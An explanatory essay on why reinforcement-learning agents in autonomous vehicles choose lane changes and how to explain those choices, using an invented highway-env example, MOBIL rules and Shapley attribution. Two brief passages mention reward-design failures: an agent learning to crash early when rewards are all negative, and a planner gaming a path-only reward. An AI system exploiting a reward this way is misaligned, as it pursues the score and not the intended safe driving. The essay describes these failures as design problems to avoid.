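# Explaining lane changes chosen by reinforcement learning in autonomous vehicles

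## How a reinforcement-learning agent decides to change lanes

On a motorway, an autonomous vehicle's software decides about once a second whether to keep its lane, move to another or change speed. Engineers have long written the rules for that choice by hand. Reinforcement learning replaces these rules with trial and error. A program called the agent tries actions in traffic, usually simulated, receives a numerical reward after each one for how well things went, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward. It learns a policy, which maps each traffic situation to an action. A policy can drive well and still output only the action, or a score for each action. Anyone who has to explain why the car moved left must therefore build the explanation separately, and it helps to know what information the agent received and what it computed.

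Liao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making Strategy on Highway for Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the driving software into four modules. Perception turns sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, decision-making picks a behaviour such as braking or changing lanes, planning works out a path, and control operates the vehicle to follow it. The word "planner" covers both decision-making and planning. A lane-changing agent usually handles decision-making. Some designs add a runtime safety rule, a fixed check that can overrule the agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) use a rule that substitutes braking or a steady speed when the gap to another vehicle is too small. One therefore has to check that the agent chose a manoeuvre before explaining it.

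### An invented lane change

The running example and its numbers are invented. The ego vehicle, the one whose decision needs explaining, drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the middle lane of three. A truck 40 m ahead in the same lane is moving at 20 m/s. A car in the left lane is 30 m behind the ego vehicle and moving at 30 m/s. The agent moves left, in front of the faster car.

Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it closes. For the truck, that is 40 / (25 − 20) = 8 seconds. For the car behind, once the ego vehicle is in its lane, it is 30 / (30 − 25) = 6 seconds. These figures are exact only if the distances are clear gaps and every speed stays constant, but real drivers would adjust their speed. The lane change still replaces an 8-second margin with a 6-second one, and the new margin depends partly on whether the driver behind brakes.

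A common place to train such an agent is highway-env, an open-source simulator of a straight multilane road. The state, meaning everything the agent receives about the situation at one moment, is by default a small table. highway-env's *Observations* page gives it one row per vehicle and five columns: whether the row describes a real vehicle, its position along and across the road, and its speed in both directions. With positions and speeds set relative to the ego vehicle, the rows that matter in the example look like this (lanes are 4 m wide, negative y is to the left, and the ego vehicle's own speed stays absolute):

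| Row | Presence | x (m) | y (m) | Speed along road (m/s) | Speed across road (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Truck | 1 | 40 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Car in left lane | 1 | −30 | −4 | 5 | 0 |

The second row does not show that the vehicle is a truck. Brake lights and indicators are missing too, so even a plausible explanation that cites them would be wrong about this agent.

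Configuration settings also affect what information reaches the network. By default, the simulator omits vehicles more than two vehicle lengths behind the ego vehicle from the table, according to highway-env's *Source code for highway_env.road.road*. An agent with that setting would move left without any input about the car 30 m behind. The example assumes that the designers changed the setting to include rear vehicles. Scaling can also hide information. One sample configuration in the highway-env documentation gives speeds a range of −20 to 20 m/s, and by default the software clips values outside the range. Ego speeds of 25 and 30 m/s then both reach the network as 1.0.

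For each table, the agent chooses one of five actions, which highway-env's *Actions* page lists as lane left, idle (keep), lane right, faster and slower. The actions set a target lane and a target speed, and simple controllers steer and accelerate the vehicle. If an action is unavailable, such as a left move from the leftmost lane, the simulator treats it as idle. By default, the agent makes one decision per second.

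### Reward and discounting

The reward is the number that the designers attach to each step of training. By default highway-env weights a collision at −1, driving at full speed at 0.4 and driving in the rightmost lane at 0.1. The speed part grows evenly from nothing at 20 m/s to its full value at 30 m/s, and the lane part shrinks evenly towards the left. A lane change in itself earns and costs nothing. The highway-env code adds the parts and rescales the sum so that −1 becomes 0 and 0.5 becomes 1. On a three-lane road the arithmetic for one second of driving comes out as follows:

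| Situation, no collision | Sum of parts | Reward after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Middle lane, 20 m/s, behind the truck | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Middle lane, 25 m/s | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Left lane, 25 m/s | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Left lane, 30 m/s | 0.40 | 0.93 |

Moving left lowers the immediate reward by 0.03, but it raises later rewards if the agent can then speed up instead of settling in behind the truck. A crash brings a reward near zero and ends the run, so the agent mainly loses the rewards it would have earned by driving on. The rescaling avoids negative rewards, which highway-env's *Rewards* page rules out because an agent that expects only losses may learn to crash early to stop them.

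According to the same page, the designers did not reward a safe following distance because they wanted the reward to be as simple as possible. They expected the agent to learn to keep its distance anyway, since a car in front may brake at any time. The default reward also has no term for the driver behind, so the agent loses nothing for making a car in the left lane brake hard, provided they don't collide. Baheri and colleagues, by contrast, include a term for distance to the vehicle ahead. Without seeing the reward function, it is hard to tell whether "it left enough room" could have been part of the agent's reason.

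An agent that looked only at the next second would never pay the 0.03. Training therefore aims at the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.8 in the sample training script on highway-env's *Getting Started* page, while Baheri and colleagues set it to 0.9. With one decision per second, a reward six seconds away, when the example's rear collision would occur, counts for 26% of its full value at 0.8 and 53% at 0.9. The discount factor also limits the sum of discounted rewards, which cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) if no single reward exceeds 1. This limit is 5 when γ is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9.

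### From Q-values to an action

A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the discounted return if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The example's agent has these:

| Action | Q-value |
|---|---|
| Left | 8.4 |
| Keep | 8.1 |
| Right | 7.6 |

The two speed actions have lower values. Values of this size are consistent with a discount factor of 0.9. While driving, the agent decides only by picking the action with the highest value, so it moves left.

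The 8.1 for keep is the value of keeping the lane for one more decision and then following the policy, which may well mean moving left a second later. The margin of 0.3 is therefore the estimated loss in value from a short delay. It doesn't measure how much better overtaking is than staying behind the truck, so reading it as a reason to overtake can mislead.

Where do the estimates come from? Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, set out the standard method for an agent with the same five actions. If the Q-values were perfect, each would equal the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the best action after it. Q-learning turns this condition into a training target:

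target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the state one step later, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. Suppose the agent moves left, receives a reward of 0.80, and reaches a state where its highest estimate for any action is 8.6. The target is 0.80 + 0.9 × 8.6 = 8.54. The agent's earlier estimate for moving left was 8.4, so training raises it slightly.

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are too many possible states to list a score for every action in each one. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead computes the scores with a neural network, which takes the state as input and outputs one score per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between each score and its target. To keep training stable, a replay buffer stores past steps for use in mixed order, and a second, slower-changing copy of the network supplies the targets.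 The agent also takes occasional random actions during training to gather experience of moves it currently scores low. The sample script from highway-env uses two layers of 256 units and trains for 20,000 steps, which takes about 25 minutes on a laptop. With five rows of five numbers as input and five scores as output, such a network has roughly 74,000 adjustable weights.

In policy-gradient methods, the network outputs the policy directly, as probabilities of actions or as a distribution over steering and throttle settings, instead of scoring every action. Training makes actions more likely when they turned out better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the best-known of these methods, limits how far each update can go. It compares an action's new probability with its old one and gives no credit for change beyond a set band. If the band is 20% and the old probability was 0.50,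 a rise past 0.60 earns no further credit in that round. PPO also learns an estimate of how good the situation is as a whole, but it doesn't produce separate action scores, such as 8.1 and 8.4, that could be compared. Wan, Li and Kusari (2024), in *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, trained a PPO agent in highway-env that controls throttle and steering directly. With continuous controls like these, a lane change is a series of steering commands that an observer groups under that name, not a single action the agent chooses.

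### How far this has reached real roads

Most studies of learned lane changes are simulations. Baheri, Liao, Wan and their colleagues all tested in simulators. Yan and colleagues did too in 2026, but added a virtual-reality rig with a human driver. Yan and colleagues' agent received exact positions and speeds from the simulator rather than from sensors. On a road, a perception system can miss the car behind or get its speed wrong, and an explanation computed from the table would contain the same mistake. Wan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that practical vehicles still mostly relied on finite state machines, which are hand-tuned rules for switching between behaviours. They attributed this to the difficulty of understanding what a learned policy is doing.

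Developers' papers from 2025 and 2026 report using reinforcement learning in planners on real vehicles, alongside imitation of human driving. Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce recorded expert trajectories. *SimWAM* (2026) argues that this confines the planner to demonstrated behaviour and reflects driving quality only indirectly, whereas a reward can target that quality directly.

The clearest example is the planner in *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese company Horizon Robotics. One network, trained first by imitation, proposes a set of possible paths. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, scores each path from 0 to 1 and ranks them. The work is split this way because a single reward number is a poor guide for adjusting a whole path point by point but suits a network that outputs a single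 score. Feedback from simulated driving also adjusts the first network, but only in how the car moves forward along its path. Gao and colleagues report 56% fewer collisions on benchmarks than strong imitation-trained planners. In the abstract, they also claim better perceived safety and smoother driving in real traffic, which is weaker evidence than a collision rate. If this planner had made the invented lane change, answering "why left?" would mean explaining why the first network proposed a path to the left and why the second scored it above the others.

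NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) also begins with supervised training. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for the quality of its planned path, the quality of its written reasoning, and how well the two match. The paper reports road tests in a city, in which the model took 99 milliseconds to turn input into a plan. Neither of these systems learned to drive by reinforcement learning alone, and two developers' accounts of their own products don't establish what the rest of the industry does.

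Adding a reinforcement-learning stage can change a planner's behaviour considerably, for better or worse depending on the reward. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a released planner completed 82.2% of simulated test events. Further imitation training raised this to 84.4%, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to 95.2%. When the same paper used a reward that scored only the planned path, and not what happened after the car executed it, the planner got its best scores on recorded drives but its lowest success rate when it controlled the car.

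Trials on real vehicles can be very small. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested three versions of a driving model on a full-size car, with five trials of the target situation per version. The original version passed safely once, and one of the retrained versions passed safely four times. The model controlled only the car's speed in these trials, so there were no lane changes to explain.

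## What a reason for a lane change must contain, and why the network gives none

In the invented lane change, the agent moved left because "left" scored 8.4 and "keep" scored 8.1. Hardly anyone who asks why the car moved left could use this answer. Which answer is useful depends on who is asking and what they have to do next.

Passengers often want no explanation. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of the research, cites a study in which people tended to see more need for explanations in near-crashes and emergencies than in ordinary driving. Pulling out 30 m ahead of a faster car could feel like a near-crash. Passengers who do ask may expect to hear about goals. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), participants watched a video of a self-driving car without learning its goal, then rated how far an explanation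 dealt with the car's goals, the actions of other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws. "It wanted to get past the truck" would be a natural explanation of the invented lane change, but the agent has five scores and no stored goal of passing anything.

A safety driver, who sits at the wheel during tests and takes over when the software errs, needs the explanation before the manoeuvre is complete. At constant speeds, the car behind would arrive in six seconds. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) describes a car that tells its passenger it will continue through a crosswalk because it has detected no pedestrian. A passenger who can see a pedestrian then knows to act. Similarly, if the car announced "Moving left, no car detected behind", a safety driver who could see a car in the mirror would know to act.

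Engineers need more detail because they have to decide what to change. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) contrasts them with lay users, who may be satisfied with a simple account of the decision. After the invented lane change, an engineer would want to know whether any fault lay in the input table, the reward or the training.

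A crash investigator has to reconstruct a single moment. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical collision between two cars that are both turning left at a junction without signals. The autonomous car has stored its action, an explanation and an estimate of the remaining risk, and investigators use these to work out which car was at fault. The paper doesn't test such a recorder, but the example shows that the investigator depends on what the car saved at the time.

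An approval authority needs to know about future lane changes. The same paper suggests that a regulator might run a set of safety tests and require a certain pass rate, such as 90%. An explanation of one lane change would be of little use in that assessment. The authority would want to know under what conditions the policy pulls out in front of faster cars.

### Cause, explanation and justification

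The cause of the lane change is the combination of the table of positions and speeds, the network's weights, and the step that picks the highest score. An explanation describes that cause in a way someone can use. A justification shows that the lane change was acceptable, for instance because the driver behind had room to slow down gently and traffic law allowed the move.

Philosophers draw similar distinctions for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which the person took to count in its favour. It adds explanatory reasons, which explain an action without necessarily justifying it or having motivated the person. Othello's belief that Desdemona has been unfaithful explains why he kills her, but nothing justifies the killing, since she was faithful. A government might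 tax sugary drinks because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar ones. The tax could still reduce child obesity, which would be a good reason for it.

Both kinds of mismatch can arise with a lane-changing agent. Suppose the designers had kept the simulator's default setting, so that the table omitted the car 30 m behind in the left lane. A faithful explanation would be that the agent responded to the traffic ahead and received no information about that car. This explanation would show that the lane change was unjustified. If the car had been 200 m behind instead, the lane change would have been safe, but only by luck, because the agent would have done the same with the car at 30 m. An investigator who checked only whether the manoeuvre was safe would miss the fault.

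Atakishiyev and colleagues conflate explanation with justification in their junction example when they describe the car as providing an explanation as a justification for its action. A stored explanation can help investigators establish why the car turned. To decide whether it should have turned, they need evidence other than the car's explanation to establish the right of way, the speeds and the gaps.

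A justification also depends on whether the action is judged by the facts or by the information the agent had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who orders a gin and tonic, gets a glass of petrol and reasonably believes it is his drink. Some philosophers hold that he has no reason to drink it, because only the facts count, while others hold that his belief gives him one. Similarly, if a radar fault hid the car in the left lane, the lane change may have been acceptable given the data the planner received but unacceptable given the actual traffic. An investigator needs to judge it both ways, because that pair of results points to a fault in perception rather than in the planner.

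### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is intrinsic, or built in, if a person can read it off the mechanism that makes the decision, such as a policy written as a list of rules. It is post-hoc if a separate procedure computes it for a finished model. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses this distinction in reviewing more than 250 papers. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* instead uses "post-hoc" for explanations that come after the robot has acted. An explanation could be post-hoc only in the first sense if a vehicle ran a separate explanation procedure within milliseconds and displayed the result during the manoeuvre.

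The passenger and the investigator mostly need local explanations, which cover one choice of action, while the approval authority needs a global explanation, which describes the policy as a whole. A correct local explanation may not apply to other situations, even similar ones. Knowing why the agent moved left with a car 30 m behind doesn't tell anyone what it would do if the car were 20 m behind. Saulières also treats a sequence of actions as something to explain in its own right, which suits agents that steer directly, like the one Wan and colleagues trained.

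An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the decision, and plausible to the degree that it sounds right to a person. "It moved left because the truck was slower" is highly plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the agent still preferred left with the truck removed from the table. A faithful explanation can also sound odd. For example, if clipping gives the network the same value when its own car is moving at 25 m/s and at 30 m/s, a correct explanation may have to mention that the agent could not distinguish those speeds.

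### A rule that comes with its reason

Traffic researchers have a lane-change rule whose reasons anyone can read. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, describe MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes". It compares how hard the affected drivers would accelerate or brake with and without the lane change. To predict this, it needs a separate model of how people follow the car ahead. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

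acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead, and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The driver's desired gap, s\*, is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, a time gap T multiplied by the speed, and an extra distance for closing speed. The constants a and b are the driver's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking. For a "normal" driver, Kesting and colleagues set a = 1.4 m/s², b = 2 m/s², s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s and v₀ = 120 km/h (33.3 m/s).

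MOBIL allows a lane change only if it passes two tests. The safety test requires that the new follower, the car that would end up behind, doesn't have to brake harder than a limit:

new follower's acceleration after the change ≥ −b_safe

Kesting and colleagues put b_safe at about 4 m/s². *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024) gives the incentive test in its standard form:

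(ã_c − a_c) + p · [(ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o)] > Δa_th

The letters c, n and o stand for the car changing lanes, its new follower and its old follower, and the tilde marks acceleration after the change. The politeness factor p sets how much the other drivers' losses count, and the threshold Δa_th prevents lane changes for trivial gains.

In the running example, the new follower drives at 30 m/s and would close on the ego vehicle at 5 m/s from 30 m away. The gap this driver wants is 2 + 45 + 44.8 = 91.8 m. The follower's acceleration would be 1.4 × [1 − 0.656 − (91.8/30)²], or −12.6 m/s². This braking is more than three times the safety limit, so the lane change fails the safety test.

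The incentive test gives a different result. Behind the truck, the ego vehicle would have to brake at 4.2 m/s². In the left lane, assuming nobody is ahead, it could accelerate at just under 1.0 m/s², a gain of 5.2. The new follower would go from accelerating gently to braking hard, a loss of 13.1. With p at 0.2 and no car behind in the middle lane, the total is the ego vehicle's gain minus 0.2 times the follower's loss, or about 2.5, well above the threshold of 0.2. With p at 0.5, the lane change would fail the test.

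A person can use these numbers to write a complete reason for staying in lane. Moving left would have let the ego vehicle avoid braking behind the truck, but the driver behind would want 92 m of space and have only 30 m, and the safety limit takes priority over any gain. Nearly half of the 92 m comes from the closing speed. With the other numbers unchanged, the lane change would pass the safety test once the gap exceeded about 51 m. This reason includes the case for the move, the case against it, how the rule decided between them and what would have changed the result.

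A readable reason can still rest on a bad assumption. In a later paper, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, found that the IDM overreacts when a car cuts in at a small gap and a low closing speed. The model's drivers brake as if the car ahead might make an emergency stop at any moment, whereas real drivers assume that it probably won't. The paper adds a correction based on the more relaxed assumption that the car ahead will hold its current acceleration for the next few seconds. For the running example, the choice of model changes the verdict:

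| Assumption about the driver behind | Braking after the lane change (m/s²) | Safety test, limit 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the original IDM | 12.6 | Fails |
| Follows the corrected model of 2009 | 2.5 | Passes |
| Brakes steadily, just enough to avoid contact | 0.4 | Passes |

With the corrected model and p at 0.2, the lane change also passes the incentive test, so MOBIL would make the same change as the agent. The figure of 12.6 m/s² is a poor prediction of how hard the driver behind would brake, since it exceeds the 8 m/s² that Kesting and colleagues take as the physical limit. But the assumption is explicit in the rule, so a critic can find and replace it.

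The same is true of its settings. Kesting and colleagues apply the safety test to a car travelling at 50 km/h, 50 m from a traffic light that turns amber. Stopping would take initial braking of about 3.6 m/s², so the car drives on if b_safe is 2 m/s² and stops if it is 4 m/s². Anyone who disagrees with the outcome can dispute the value of b_safe, though there may be little evidence for that value. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) took standard MOBIL settings from the literature because lane changes were too rare in its recorded motorway traffic to estimate them reliably.

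### Why the learned policy has no such reason to give

An engineer can print all of the roughly 74,000 weights of the deep Q-network in the running example and recompute the 8.4 exactly, but no weight corresponds to b_safe or to the politeness factor. Each of the 256 units in the first layer computes its own weighted sum of all 25 numbers in the table, and the next layer combines the results again. Changing one weight can shift the scores of several actions in many traffic situations, most of them unrelated to the lane change in question. The network may have learned something close to "don't make the driver behind brake hard", but any such rule is spread over many weights, and a person would have to discover it by experiment.

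The reward combines separate considerations into one number before the network learns from it, and training uses only that number. With highway-env's default settings, a second in the right lane at 22.5 m/s and a second in the left lane at 25 m/s both earn 0.80, and the agent can't tell from the total how much came from speed and how much from lane position. The reward that Wan and colleagues designed combines speed, position in the lane, steering and distance to the car ahead, with weights they chose by experiment. It drops to zero both when a collision is imminent and when the car is driving slower than 20 m/s, so it doesn't distinguish a near-crash from slow driving. MOBIL tests safety separately, and no gain in speed can outweigh a failed test.

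A Q-value then adds up many such future rewards. Moving left slightly lowers the agent's reward in the next second, so its whole advantage comes from what the agent expects afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, just over half of the total weight falls on rewards at least six seconds away. The Q-value doesn't show which events are expected to produce those rewards, and very different futures can produce the same number. A trouble-free drive that earned 0.84 every second would have a value of 8.4. So would a drive in the left lane at 30 m/s that earned 0.93 every second but had a one-in-ten chance of crashing at the start and earning nothing. An approval authority would regard these as very different decisions.

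Wan and colleagues point to a related problem in training. A crash can happen long after the acceleration or steering movement that led to it, so it is hard to tell which action was responsible, and the agent may learn to avoid the wrong one.

It is also hard to tell which input an agent reacted to when two inputs usually occur together. Suppose that in the simulated traffic the slow vehicles ahead were nearly always close as well, because the ego vehicle kept catching up with them. An agent that reacted to the small gap would then make almost the same choices as one that reacted to the low speed, but "It moved left because the truck was slow" would be true only of the second. Their choices would differ only in an unusual case, such as a truck close ahead that was travelling just as fast as the ego vehicle. Wan and colleagues describe an earlier study of a network that steered from camera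 images. Its researchers masked the image regions on which the network seemed to concentrate, one after another, and checked whether performance changed. Some regions turned out to be spurious.

The agent's preferences also depend on its training history, which the finished weights don't record. The 20,000 training steps in highway-env's sample script amount to about five and a half hours of driving. If a faster car appeared 30 m behind in the left lane during only a few of those seconds, the 8.4 is based on very little experience, yet it looks like any other score. Wan and colleagues trained one of their agents to imitate another before reinforcement learning began, so a habit of pulling out early might have come from the agent it copied. With a written rule, an engineer can ask who chose the limit and why. To trace a network's preference, someone has to keep the training data and the earlier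 versions, or retrain the agent under different conditions.

### Do human drivers do any better?

A sceptic could object that this standard is too high, because we license human drivers who may not meet it. A driver who says she changed lanes because the truck was slow may have made up that reason afterwards.

A person's fluent answer is weak evidence of what caused their action. The government with shares in the drinks company could cite child obesity sincerely or insincerely, and its statement alone wouldn't show which reason it acted on. Watching drivers doesn't reveal their reasons either. The Delft University of Technology lecture *Lateral driving behaviour* divides motorway lane changes into mandatory, desired and courtesy changes, and notes that observation yields "no reasoning, only events". A driver who moves left to overtake and one who moves left to let someone join the motorway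 can follow the same path. These examples don't establish how often drivers invent their reasons.

If people's stories about their own driving are unreliable, a system that produces similar stories about a network has the same problem, so the objection is a better reason to distrust fluent answers than to accept them from cars. A driver's story is also easier to interpret. When a driver says she checked her mirror, a listener knows roughly what that involves and what she would probably have done had she seen a car. Nobody can assume the same of a network that received 25 numbers. A manufacturer may also install the same policy in thousands of cars, so an error in it can spread much further than one driver's bad habit.

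An engineer who has saved the table can rerun the network's decision with the rear car at 20 m or 60 m, or with the truck removed, and see whether the agent still moves left. This is one advantage the network has over a driver, who can't be put back into the same second of traffic with one thing changed.

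## Measuring which vehicles and features drove the decision

Attribution methods give each vehicle, or each input in the table, a number for how much it contributed to a decision. In the running example, the quantity to explain is the margin Q(left) − Q(keep), which was 0.3. Here it is for every combination of the two other vehicles, assuming that the agent's best action is always either left or keep:

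| Other vehicles present | Q(left) − Q(keep) | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.2 | Keep |
| Truck only | 1.0 | Left |
| Rear car only | −0.6 | Keep |
| Both | 0.3 | Left |

### Saliency

Saliency measures how strongly a network's output responds to a change in one part of its input. Perturbation saliency makes the change and records the difference. If M(s) is the margin in state s, then:

saliency of vehicle i = M(s) − M(s without i)

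For the truck this is 0.3 − (−0.6) = 0.9, and for the rear car it is 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7. The truck counted in favour of the lane change, and without it the agent would have kept its lane. The rear car counted against the change.

The two effects add up to 0.2, although the margin is 0.5 higher in the actual traffic than on the empty road. The totals differ because the method removes each vehicle only while the other is still there. This can mislead badly when two vehicles have the same effect. If two slow trucks were driving one behind the other, removing either would leave the lane blocked, so both might score close to zero even though the agent moved left because of slow traffic.

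Gradient saliency uses the derivative of the margin with respect to each input:

saliency of input i = ∂M / ∂sᵢ

One backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the margin with respect to each of the 25 numbers in the table. If the derivative for the truck's distance were −0.02 per metre, one extra metre would lower the margin by about 0.02. The derivative holds only for small changes, so the margin might not reach zero with the truck 15 m further away. If the software clips speeds above 20 m/s, the derivative with respect to the ego vehicle's real speed is zero at 25 m/s, even if speed strongly affects the margin at 15 m/s. Ranking a score per metre against a score per metre per second also requires choosing how large a change in distance and in speed to compare.

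### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who produce it together. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate them with a parliament of three parties holding 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties have a majority and none has one alone, so each gets a third of the credit for a successful vote. For a lane change, the players are the vehicles or the inputs, and the payoff is the margin. The formula is:

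φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of players, v(C) is the payoff with only the players in group C, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out player i. The factorials make the result an average over all the orders in which the players could arrive. With two vehicles there are two orders:

| Order of arrival | Truck adds | Rear car adds |
|---|---|---|
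| Truck, then rear car | 1.0 − (−0.2) = 1.2 | 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7 |
| Rear car, then truck | 0.3 − (−0.6) = 0.9 | −0.6 − (−0.2) = −0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +1.05 | −0.55 |

On an empty road the agent slightly prefers to keep its lane, so the margin in favor of changing lanes is −0.2. The truck raises this margin by 1.05 and the rear car lowers it by 0.55, which accounts for the whole change from −0.2 to 0.3.

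The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the credit that has four properties, which Beechey and colleagues set out as axioms. The contributions add up to the total change. Two players who always add the same amount as each other get the same credit, and a player who never adds anything gets none. Contributions to a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the contributions to each game. An engineer can therefore compute the contributions to Q(left) and Q(keep) separately and subtract them to get the contributions to the difference.

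Under the rule about players who add nothing, the rear car's contribution would have been exactly zero if the simulator had omitted it from the table, as it does by default. A value of −0.55 shows that the agent received information about the car and that this information counted against moving left. It doesn't show that the agent had any regard for the driver behind. With highway-env's default reward, which has no term for making others brake, the whole effect could come from the risk of a collision.

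The average of 1.05 also doesn't show that the truck adds 1.2 on an otherwise empty road but only 0.9 when the rear car is there. It doesn't separate the effect of the truck's distance from that of its speed, or show how close the rear car would have had to be for the agent to stay in lane. Dividing 1.05 by 1.60 and calling the truck "66% responsible" would be wrong, because the two vehicles had opposite effects on the decision.

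### Scores, actions and outcomes

The Shapley values depend on which quantity the engineer divides. If the engineer divides the action itself, counting left as 1 and keep as 0, the truck's value is 1 and the rear car's is 0, because the agent moves left when, and only when, the truck is present, with or without the rear car. Someone who saw only these values might conclude that the agent ignored the rear car, even though that car reduced the margin from 1.0 to 0.3.

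Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things that an attribution can explain: the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and a prediction of the outcome, such as a Q-value. In their example, a car follows road signs to its destination and turns right at a junction where both routes are equally long. The sign explains the turn but doesn't affect the length of the journey. Attributing an outcome requires working out the return the agent would actually collect if it had to choose with some of its inputs missing. They argue that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning often confused these three things and didn't explain outcomes at all. By the same reasoning, the +1.05 doesn't show that moving left because of the truck led to better driving.

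### The cost of computing them

Two vehicles require four runs of the network. Treating all 25 numbers as separate players would require about 34 million combinations for a single decision, many of them averaged over many possible traffic situations. Beechey and colleagues say that a version of Minesweeper with 16 inputs and about 175,000 states is near the limit of exact computation.

Most users therefore rely on estimates, usually called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP starts from a base value, the output when the inputs are unknown, and adds a contribution for each input until it reaches the actual output. Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering applied it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (2021) to an agent that controls a car's acceleration on a single-lane road. At one point on the test route, the agent accelerated fully, an action of 1.0. The base value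 was 0.08, and the largest contribution, 1.45, came from the current speed limit. The values add up only approximately because the procedure explains a simplified approximation of the network.

In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train a separate network to predict the Shapley values for any state. Once trained, the network can explain a decision without a new calculation over all combinations of features, and further training can update the explanations as the policy changes. This could make attribution practical for every decision on a long drive. They prove that the values are exact if the network is flexible enough and its training reaches the best possible solution, which is not guaranteed in practice.

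Its last step also makes errors harder to notice. If the predicted contributions don't add up to the required total, the method spreads the difference equally among them. Suppose it predicted +0.9 for the truck and −0.2 for the rear car. These add up to 0.7 instead of the required 0.5, so the method would subtract 0.1 from each and report +0.8 and −0.3. The total is now correct, but the values are still far from +1.05 and −0.55. To check such an estimate, an engineer would have to compute some cases exactly.

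### What counts as an absent vehicle

A network with 25 inputs always needs 25 numbers, so removing the truck from the input means replacing its numbers with others, known as the baseline. For whole vehicles, an empty road is a sensible baseline because the simulator can produce one. The engineer still has to delete the truck and let the simulator rebuild the table, because highway-env puts unused rows at the bottom. Filling the truck's row with zeros and leaving the rear car below it would create a table that never appeared in training.

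Removing a single input is harder. Positions in the table are relative to the ego vehicle, so setting the truck's distance to zero without changing its lane puts it in the same space as the ego vehicle, rather than marking its distance as unknown. A replacement value taken from another moment in the recorded traffic can have the same effect, for example if it comes from a car that was driving alongside. The network still returns scores for these impossible situations, and they are averaged with the rest even though nothing in its training made them sensible. Liessner and colleagues therefore avoided random test inputs and used states from new simulated drives. The situations they explained were realistic, but a SHAP procedure can still mix values from different moments when it fills in missing inputs.

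One remedy is to draw the missing values only from states that match the known ones. If the truck's speed is known to be 20 m/s, its distance comes from moments when the vehicle ahead was moving at that speed. This is called the conditional approach, while mixing values freely is called the marginal approach. The conditional approach avoids impossible traffic but can credit an input that the network doesn't use.

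In a road-sign example from Beechey and colleagues, a car meets two signs, one pointing right with 10 miles to go and one pointing left with 2 miles to go. The car's policy depends only on the direction. At the first sign, knowing all the inputs raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. The marginal approach attributes the whole 0.5 increase to the direction and none to the distance, but it has to run the policy on signs that don't exist, such as "left, 10 miles". The conditional approach attributes 0.25 to each, because the distance alone is enough to identify the sign.

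Supporters of the marginal approach value its guarantee that an unused input gets zero credit. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach, arguing that a policy's response to an undefined state can't be interpreted and that trained networks tend to use every input a little anyway. The marginal approach suits an investigator who wants to know whether the policy used the truck's speed, but its result is reliable only if the substituted traffic could exist. If slow vehicles in the training traffic were nearly always also close, the conditional approach would divide the credit between speed and distance even for an agent that used only one of them.

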